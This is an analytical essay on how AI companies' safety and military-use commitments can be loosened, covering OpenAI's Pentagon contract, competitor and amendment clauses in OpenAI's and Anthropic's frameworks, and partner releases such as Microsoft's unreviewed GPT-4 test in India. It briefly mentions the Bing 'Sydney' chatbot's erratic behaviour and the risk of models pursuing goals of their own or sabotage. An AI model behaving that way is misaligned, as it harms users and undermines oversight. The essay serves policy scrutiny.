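The disagreement over surveillance was mainly about data the government can buy. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, citing The New York Times, reports that the Pentagon wanted to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Anthropic would have let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law, but wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data. Emil Michael,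 the Pentagon official in the talks, said that losing access to publicly available information would hurt military readiness. A limit to "lawful" uses would not have settled the disagreement, because a government can often buy such data legally.

On 27 February the government said it was designating Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own deal the same day, hours after its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

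### OpenAI's red lines and its contract

OpenAI named three uses that it would not allow and published part of its contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Its public promises are simpler and stricter than the contract clauses in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Public red line | Published contract terms |
|---|---|
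| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with listed laws; since 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" such weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | The system will not take over decisions that require human approval under the same authorities |

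Everything else falls under a general permission to use the system for "all lawful purposes". The clauses on weapons and automated decisions apply only where some other rule already requires a human, so they add little to existing law. If the Department relaxed its policy on human control, the weapons clause could weaken too. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. However, the only Department policy with a specific date in the published text is the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. Unpublished clauses may specify which versions of the other policies apply, but The Intercept (2026) noted in March that OpenAI had released "only snippets" of the deal.

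The amendment of 2 March improved the agreement by covering purchased personal data, the issue that had stalled Anthropic's talks. OpenAI said the Department had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. But the amendment prohibits only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so it may allow an agency to gather material on Americans while pursuing someone else. It protects people outside the United States only if they are US nationals or otherwise count as US persons. Irion argues in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans* that limiting only domestic surveillance leaves the rest of the world a legitimate target.

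OpenAI also relies on technical control. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part in the work. This may protect the red lines better than the contract does, because a classifier can block a request before anyone argues about its legality. But the Pentagon could object if OpenAI blocked a use the Pentagon considered lawful. OpenAI retains "full discretion" over its safeguards, while the Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, and the published clauses do not settle which term would prevail.

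The company also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only deal rules out. This restriction makes weapons with onboard models harder to build, but it doesn't stop a model in a data centre from helping to select or rank targets for a weapon that receives instructions over a network.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. One document described "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) describes the dispute that followed, which is mainly about whether OpenAI ever agreed to this wording.

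There was some reason to think that the contract had been signed in this form. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and the government had not marked any of the documents as drafts. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicated that OpenAI had accepted that version of the contract. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version.

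The lawyer withdrew that confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, and later said the document was not final. OpenAI's spokesperson said the Pentagon had proposed the wording, but "We rejected that language". A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI. These denials are probably true of the current agreement, because they are specific and the full contract would show if they were false. The public cannot check them, because the 27 February version still has a section on "Mission Models" but the government blacked out all its text.

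It is also unclear what the phrase would have required. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that it probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant something milder, because public models refuse many requests that are routine for an army, such as ChatGPT's refusal to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. A developer could remove such refusals for authorised military tasks and keep the filters against biological weapons. But the document did not identify which requests the models should accept. Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers, by contrast, specify permitted and prohibited activities, so outsiders can at least see how far those exemptions extend.

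OpenAI has said it is not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models. That statement rules out a model with no guardrails, but it is compatible with a model that has safety training and still rarely refuses military requests.

### Two court rulings

Anthropic challenged its designations under two laws, with different results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under the other law by 2–1. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

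The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That reasoning could matter to other suppliers, because a developer needs some of that ability to keep its promises after delivering a model. OpenAI's red lines, for example, depend on its power to run and update the classifiers, so the government could in principle make the same complaint about OpenAI.

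### Who should decide, and who can check

The Pentagon has a serious argument based on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, while an AI company's executives answer mainly to their board and shareholders. The law firm Hogan Lovells observes that a defence customer may see a supplier's restrictions as a private company's attempt to constrain sovereign decisions. Khlaaf, who criticised the "minimal refusal" language, is also worried about companies making decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility. In practice, a commander also cannot base plans on a tool that its supplier might restrict during an operation.

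Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, argues in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that a company is still free to decline a sale and that Anthropic's position was close to existing US policy. The Pentagon's directive already requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons, so she suspects that the conflict was partly about authority, or about what human judgement means in practice. She also warns that "lawful" is a flexible limit, because past administrations have reinterpreted the law to allow conduct that independent lawyers considered plainly illegal.

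Shoker mainly argues that the companies' military policies are vague by design and change often, which preserves "optionality" for their leaders. A clear ban would force executives to turn down a contract or publicly break their word, while a vague policy lets them decide later what it permits. The policy that replaced OpenAI's military ban in 2024 contained few specifics. When reporters asked about a military drone-swarm trial with OpenAI's open models, the company replied that the trial had to comply with its usage policy, which people could read in several ways. Shoker also notes that the new red line forbids using OpenAI's technology to "direct" autonomous weapons, so a model might still be part of one.

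Shoker also criticizes Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested he might support fully autonomous weapons in some cases once the technology was reliable enough. A promise that depends on reliability may no longer apply when the models improve, and the company would presumably decide when they were reliable enough.

Her account of the motive is harder to prove than her account of the wording. She often gave feedback on OpenAI's military policies, but she presents her argument as opinion and relies only on public reporting. Some of the vagueness may have a more innocent cause. She acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of adequate human control over a weapon, so even a company that wanted a precise rule would have trouble writing one. Whatever its cause, the vagueness gives leaders more freedom and makes it harder for the public to hold them to a promise.

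Secrecy also weakens the democratic argument for leaving these decisions to governments, because legislators and voters cannot oversee terms they have not seen. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Warren's office complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost no details of its agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on classified systems. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February contract. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence of what those companies agreed, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

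The Pentagon says it wants to avoid depending on a single company. An analysis from Fudan University points out that having several suppliers also weakens each company's power to enforce its own usage policy, because the military can turn to a competitor. The limits on military use then depend increasingly on government procurement terms, which outsiders mostly cannot read.

Military secrecy is a good reason to hide which targets a model helped to analyse, but a much weaker reason to hide which kinds of use a contract forbids. OpenAI published several clauses of the latter sort the day after it reached its agreement.

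## Clauses that let a company relax or rewrite its own commitment

A company can also loosen a commitment for all its customers at once. A competitor clause lets it relax a safeguard because a rival has released a comparable model without that safeguard, and the power to amend lets it replace the text altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic have both. Under its competitor terms, OpenAI may lower a strict standard, while Anthropic has, since February 2026, promised to raise a more modest one in certain situations.

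### OpenAI's terms for lowering a safeguard

The "Marginal risk" clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in the same capability area. A rival's poorly safeguarded cybersecurity model therefore does not allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards against biological weapons under this clause.

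OpenAI may make the change only if it judges that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully increase. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to validate that they are. The internal Safety Advisory Group advises on safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The clause gives no outsider a role in confirming what the rival did.

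OpenAI's trigger for relaxing its commitment is broader than its announcement suggested. The announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. The framework itself also counts a system that a rival has developed but not released, and outsiders can rarely judge the safeguards on such a system.

Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it hasn't invoked the clause. The advisory group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards on that ground without meeting the clause's conditions, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

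### What Anthropic stopped promising alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception in a footnote, which GovAI calls an "escape clause". In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI says Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding.

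Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The plans and recommendations are close for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, access controls and security measures, and it expects them to meet its own recommendation.

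Anthropic's own commitments and its recommendations for the industry diverge for more dangerous models. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises to apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of request. It recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that would hold against well-funded groups, probably including a security level called SL4, which should stop even state-level attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations unilaterally. It lowered none of its existing protections, but it no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep the risks acceptable.

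Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company thought this uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to act, at a time when American politics had turned against regulation. It also doubted that one company could meet the hardest requirements, since the research organisation RAND had described its top security level as "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

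GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so might have forced it to pause. GovAI disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably, because it preferred an honest account of the company's constraints to a promise the company would not keep. It still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reporting duties. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also welcomes the honesty but argues that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes future agreements between companies and governments harder.

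### Anthropic's three scenarios

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the promises that depend on rivals. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model would cross it if it replaced all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or if it contributed to a doubling of the pace of AI progress that looked likely to accelerate further.

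| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no rival soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' overall reduction in risk | Yes |
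| Strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of Anthropic's promises to delay applies in a close race with one careless rival, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its rivals aren't all safe. A single secretive company could have the same effect, because Anthropic would lack strong evidence about its safety. Yet Anthropic describes a race with careless rivals as "likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

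The first scenario may already partly apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Even if a highly capable model is imminent, Anthropic would have to delay it only if there were clear evidence that no rival was close.

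If rivals' conduct is a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must approve the case along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Once Anthropic has determined that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, any Risk Report that relies partly on rivals' conduct must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with theirs. The report must also explain the benefits of going ahead and what Anthropic did to warn the public and seek regulation. These duties are more detailed than OpenAI's, but Anthropic can redact the public version of the report.

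### A payoff table for two companies

The argument for competitor clauses is that a company that holds back alone gives up a lot of influence and barely reduces the danger. Suppose two companies each have a dangerous new model that they can release now or hold until better safeguards are ready. If both hold, the chance of a catastrophe is 1%. If one releases, the chance rises to 8%, and if both do, it rises only to 10%, because an attacker needs just one unguarded model.

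If both companies make the same choice, each has 50 points of influence. If only one releases, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company would give up five points of influence to avoid one percentage point of risk, so its score is its influence minus five times the risk.

| A's choice | B's choice | Risk | A's influence | B's influence | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | 1% | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
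| Hold | Release | 8% | 20 | 80 | −20 | 40 |
| Release | Hold | 8% | 80 | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| Release | Release | 10% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If B releases, A scores −20 by holding and 0 by releasing, because by holding A would lose 30 points of influence and lower the risk by only two percentage points. If B holds, A scores 45 by holding and 40 by releasing. A promise to hold for as long as the other company does therefore suits both, and neither has to fear being the only one to hold.

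This result depends on how much the companies care about the risk. If they would give up only four points of influence to avoid each percentage point of risk, A would score 48 by releasing while B held and 46 by holding too, so each company would be tempted to break the arrangement. If they would give up more than 15 points, A would hold whatever B did. Someone who considers a catastrophe bad enough can therefore accept all the other numbers and still reject the clause.

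The conclusion that stopping alone brings little benefit also depends on B's model being a good substitute for A's. When A is far ahead, an attacker has no such substitute, which is a good reason for Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead.

### Two clauses that cancel each other

Once both companies in the example have released, each can correctly cite the other's release as its reason, and neither has broken its promise. If each waits for strong evidence that the other is holding back, they may never hold back at all.

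OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the rival should prevent a downward spiral if both companies judge safeguards accurately. But a company knows its own safeguards in detail and may see only public evidence about its rival's. Suppose companies A and B both start at 100 on a scale of protection, and each underrates the other by 10 points. B sees A at 90 and lowers its own safeguards to 91. A sees B at 81 and drops to 82. B then drops to 73 and A to 64, each believing throughout that it is the more protective. An independent evaluator could stop this at the first step by finding that A's safeguards had not changed.

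### Risk that neither company counts

The clauses rely on marginal-risk reasoning, in which a company counts only the risk that its model adds to what others have already created. In the table, the two releases together raise the risk from 1% to 10%. If either company withdrew its model, the risk would fall only to 8%, so each can truthfully say that its model adds two percentage points. These two claims cover only four of the nine points added, and neither company takes responsibility for the other five.

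The total risk can also grow over time, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every company allows releases that each add at most one percentage point, ten releases can raise the risk from 1% to 11% without any company exceeding its limit.

Marginal reasoning still makes sense when the weights of an equally capable model are already free to download, because nobody can recall them. A model that a rival runs on its own servers is different, because the rival can still add safeguards or withdraw it. If other companies relax their safeguards in response, the rival has less reason to do either.

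Anthropic partly addresses the problem by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. The public would then at least know how high the risk had become. But neither company's terms about competitors set a level of total risk at which it would stop regardless of what its rivals do.

### Pauses in 2026, and the November statement

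Both companies slowed down in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused two weeks of training for deployment and was holding back its largest planned training run, according to The Free Press Journal. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News. Anthropic could do this without its policy requiring it, since it had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

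Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delays as costly, but the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is weak evidence against the idea that investors punish any company that stops, because six weeks is short and a share price does not measure influence over rivals or governments.

Twelve days earlier, critics including the psychologist Steven Pinker had signed a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and also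 signed the statement, said in comments the institute published the same day that Anthropic was telling potential investors that self-improving AI was its competitive advantage, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Anthropic's share prospectus gives this some support. As thezvi reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without this kind of self-improvement.

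The criticism exposes a weakness in the payoff argument, which is about what A should do once B has chosen. A leading developer also influences its rivals' choices, because they would cite its releases under their competitor clauses. If Anthropic speeds up because OpenAI might, OpenAI has the same reason to speed up.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts how Amodei has answered similar criticism by listing decisions that cost Anthropic money, including delaying Mythos and filtering biology requests aggressively. These decisions are good evidence that the company will pay for safety when it chooses to, but they don't replace the earlier commitment, because rivals cannot rely on Anthropic to make the same choice next time.

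### Changing the text

A company that can amend its own policy can relax its commitments without relying on a competitor clause. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Because the company can change the policy at any time, thezvi concludes that it depends mainly on trust.

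Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as one in April 2026 that let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Others relaxed a duty that the company had found hard to meet. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued that the shorter interval had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

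A change to one footnote in May 2025 had a larger effect. The ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against the theft of model weights, had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. From 14 May, the standard therefore no longer covered an engineer with the skill to steal the weights for private gain, or an employee with no special skill whom a foreign government had recruited. Anthropic activated the standard for the first time that month, under the same name.

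Anthropic said that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. Because few employees could steal the weights, it thought they added little to the risk. This is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer, but if the thief publishes them, anyone can run the model without Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic now recommends that companies across the industry protect models that cross the research threshold from malicious insiders, including their own chief executives.

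A company can amend a commitment to remove a duty just as that duty becomes likely to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy set a higher threshold and dropped that requirement. Anthropic had not avoided the analysis, since it had published a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6.

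OpenAI's framework changed more slowly. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. The delay probably served the public better than a timely rewrite, because OpenAI had to apply a rule it had written before it knew how burdensome compliance would be.

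## Partners and affiliates that release the same model under their own rules

A company's public promise covers only its own conduct. When a developer licenses a model to a partner, the partner can usually build the model into its own products, write its own terms for users and choose its own launch dates. It has to keep the developer's promises only if the licence requires it to or if it has made the same promises itself. The partner can therefore go ahead with a release that the developer would have had to delay, without either company breaking a public promise.

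A partner has the most freedom when it holds a copy of the weights, because the developer can cut off a partner that only uses its API. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models outside OpenAI "and our technology partner Microsoft". Microsoft wrote in its statement for the summit that OpenAI also developed its new models on Microsoft's supercomputers. OpenAI could hardly have stopped a Microsoft release by cutting off access, so it would have had to rely on the contract or on Microsoft's cooperation.

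Two companies with the same owner are normally separate in law, so a promise by one doesn't automatically bind the other, but the owner can order both to follow it. A large investment gives less control than shared ownership, and the investor may get most of that control. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by January 2024, but this gave OpenAI no authority over Microsoft and presumably made OpenAI reluctant to confront its main backer.

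A partner can also gain power over whether a developer keeps its own promises. In the "merge and assist" clause of its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any developer that came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made this clause his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. Tech Brew, summarising an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, reports that as the deal closed, Amodei found that Microsoft had gained a veto over any such merger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied that the provision existed when Amodei confronted him. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made a colleague confirm it to Altman directly, according to the passage thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Altman says he does not remember this. Amodei now runs a competitor, so his account of Altman's behaviour deserves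 some caution. If he described the contract correctly, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to keep one of its main public promises.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The two companies set up a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, to review releases. Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021, well before any government asked for them. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release and before any later deployment in a product. Staff from both companies documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including through adversarial testing. The board ruled only on deployment and had no role in decisions to train a model.

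OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy models above the threshold. On paper, then, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI could release such a model without approval from a board on which the other sat. Neither company's description of the board specified what would happen if one of them released a model without that approval.

### GPT-4 in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before OpenAI had released the model. Several accounts agree that Microsoft did this without the board's approval. According to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, OpenAI director Tasha McCauley found out as she was leaving a board meeting, when an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher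 at the time, told the magazine, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

Some evidence of the test had been public for years. Fortune (2023) reported that Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, had found a complaint on Microsoft's website that a user had apparently filed in November 2022. The complaint seemed to describe the same erratic behaviour that drew wide attention in February 2023, when Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, in the United States. Users in India had therefore met the problem, and at least one had reported it, about three months before the American launch.

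Accounts differ on which model Microsoft used. In February 2023 Microsoft said that its chat tests in India had used "earlier models" dating from late 2020, according to Semafor. In June 2024 former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times about the missing approval, and Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw replied that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, in a report carried by the NZ Herald. After The New Yorker published its investigation, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Madhyamam does not quote Microsoft, but the confirmation fits the other evidence. The Wall Street Journal's 2025 account of Altman's dismissal, as summarised by Windows Central, also says that Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 without the joint board's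 approval.

It is less clear whether OpenAI objected beforehand. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the test, but also that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff. The article may also have confused the test with a later dispute. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that Microsoft went ahead with adding GPT-4 to Bing despite OpenAI's warning to move slowly because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time. The Lokmat Times summary of that report does not mention India.

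The companies also describe the approval process differently. The newspaper paraphrased Shaw as saying that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. That could suggest that the board did not yet exist in 2022, but Microsoft's own statement dates its processes to a year earlier. Kokotajlo had heard that the board learned of the India test from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and did nothing to stop the wider launch. His account and Shaw's are compatible if the companies reviewed the American launch properly after failing to review the test.

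In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* takes this account from an excerpt of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The excerpt lists the incident, along with Altman's silence about India, among the reasons the directors came to distrust him before they dismissed him in November 2023.

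The test came up again in court on 7 May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman in Oakland, California. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims* that the jury heard from two former directors and a former member of the safety team that day. According to the Piedmont Exedra, the former safety employee was Rosie Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers had called. She judged that the model posed only a small risk but that the precedent was important. Her view of the risk is more credible because it did little to help the side that had called her. The precedent is the better reason to care about the case today, because a company that skips the review of a fairly harmless model has shown that it can do the same with a dangerous one.

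The arrangement lacked a binding veto. The board could refuse its approval, but Microsoft could release the model without asking, and nobody seems to have had both the power and the will to halt the test afterwards. Microsoft's veto over OpenAI's mergers was probably much stronger. A merger requires signatures and legal filings, so a company whose consent is necessary can go to court before the deal closes. But a company that holds a model's weights can release the model just by running it on its servers. OpenAI could have had comparable power by withholding each set of weights until the joint board approved, although that would have been difficult while it was training the models on Microsoft's computers.

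The public also had no way to know that the veto had failed. OpenAI's 2023 statement described the board as part of its work on frontier risks and praised the "valuable lessons" from its review of GPT-4, which it called the first eligible deployment. The statement did not mention India. The test there broke no public pledge, because the White House commitments came a year later. But governments were reading the 2023 statement to judge whether voluntary safeguards worked, and the test was the most relevant evidence about the board.

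OpenAI's current rules do not clearly cover a similar release. Its legal framework applies to models that "OpenAI has deployed externally", and it makes two OpenAI companies responsible for compliance. Reasons for OpenAI to update its risk report include a material increase in risk from integrating a model into "OpenAI's systems". OpenAI looks for safety incidents in press reports and in activity outside its own platform, so it might discover a partner's unreviewed launch, but only after the partner's users already had the model.

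### The Pentagon and Azure OpenAI

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". WIRED reported in March 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon was experimenting with OpenAI's models during 2023 through Azure OpenAI, the version Microsoft sells on its cloud platform. OpenAI employees discovered the experiments in 2023, according to Telecom Live's *Pentagon quietly began testing OpenAI models in 2023 despite military ban*.

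A Microsoft spokesperson told WIRED that Azure OpenAI became available to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's own terms of service. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* adds that the spokesperson would not specify when the Pentagon got access, but said the service was not approved for top-secret work until 2025. The Intercept (2024) had already reported that Microsoft began selling GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023. If so, Microsoft was offering the military OpenAI's most capable model for about seven months while OpenAI's policy prohibited military use.

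Microsoft was also promoting uses much closer to combat. In an October 2023 presentation at a Pentagon training seminar hosted by the US Space Force in Los Angeles, Microsoft proposed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems, software that gives commanders an overview of the fighting and helps them coordinate artillery and air strikes. The slides listed this among "common" federal uses. Microsoft later said it was only a potential use and that the work had not begun, according to The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024).

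In response to that story, an OpenAI spokesperson said in April 2024 that the company had not sold any tools to the Department of Defense, had played no part in Microsoft's pitch, and had no partnerships with defence agencies to use its API or ChatGPT "for such purposes". All of this could be true while Microsoft sold the same models to the department through Azure, so a reader who did not know about Azure might have concluded that the Pentagon did not have them.

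It is unclear whether any of the experiments would have violated the ban if it had applied. The reports do not establish what the Pentagon did with the models in 2023, and it may have been summarising documents. The ban was also ambiguous. It listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, which could have meant all military work or only the dangerous kind. The Intercept read it as seeming to rule out any official use by the Department of Defense. Microsoft told The Intercept that its own policies governed any use of OpenAI's tools under Microsoft contracts, so OpenAI never had to choose a reading for Azure.

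OpenAI's ban applied only to its own customers. It would have covered the Pentagon only if Microsoft had put an equivalent term in its government contracts, which the developer can require through a flow-down clause. A joint safety board would not have extended the ban, because GPT-4 was by then in general release and the dispute was about who could use it and for what.

OpenAI then removed the ban as part of a larger policy rewrite, without announcing the change. The new policy prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and later added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The Intercept's *OpenAI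 Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* quotes Khlaaf, who thought the new wording emphasised flexibility and legal compliance over safety.

The rewrite brought OpenAI's rules closer to the ones Microsoft was already using to sell OpenAI's models. Two of the academics and policy analysts The Intercept consulted pointed to the Microsoft partnership, but nothing in the reporting shows that Microsoft asked for the change. Microsoft's sales may still have made the ban easier for OpenAI to drop, because a company gains little from refusing a customer that can get the same model from its partner. OpenAI has since sold to the Pentagon directly, including under its 2026 agreement for classified networks.

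Some customers may choose a model's channel for reasons unrelated to its rules. In 2024 the US military's Africa Command said Azure was the only cloud platform able to meet its needs, and the suite it described included OpenAI's tools. A customer like this picks a cloud provider for its storage, security approvals and analytics, and gets the AI model as part of the same package, under the provider's terms.

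### Grok on X and off it

Affiliates should find it easier than partners to apply one rule everywhere. Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which people can use on Musk's social network X or through a separate app and website. In early January 2026, X users were asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. After widespread condemnation, the companies introduced limits in two rounds.

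| Date | Limits on X | Separate Grok app and website |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Grok tells users who reply to it that they need a paid subscription to make or edit images | Still open to people without a subscription |
| 14–15 January | The Grok account stops editing images of real people in revealing clothing; X blocks all users from generating such images where they are illegal | X's announcement does not mention them; a researcher can still make such images on Grok.com |

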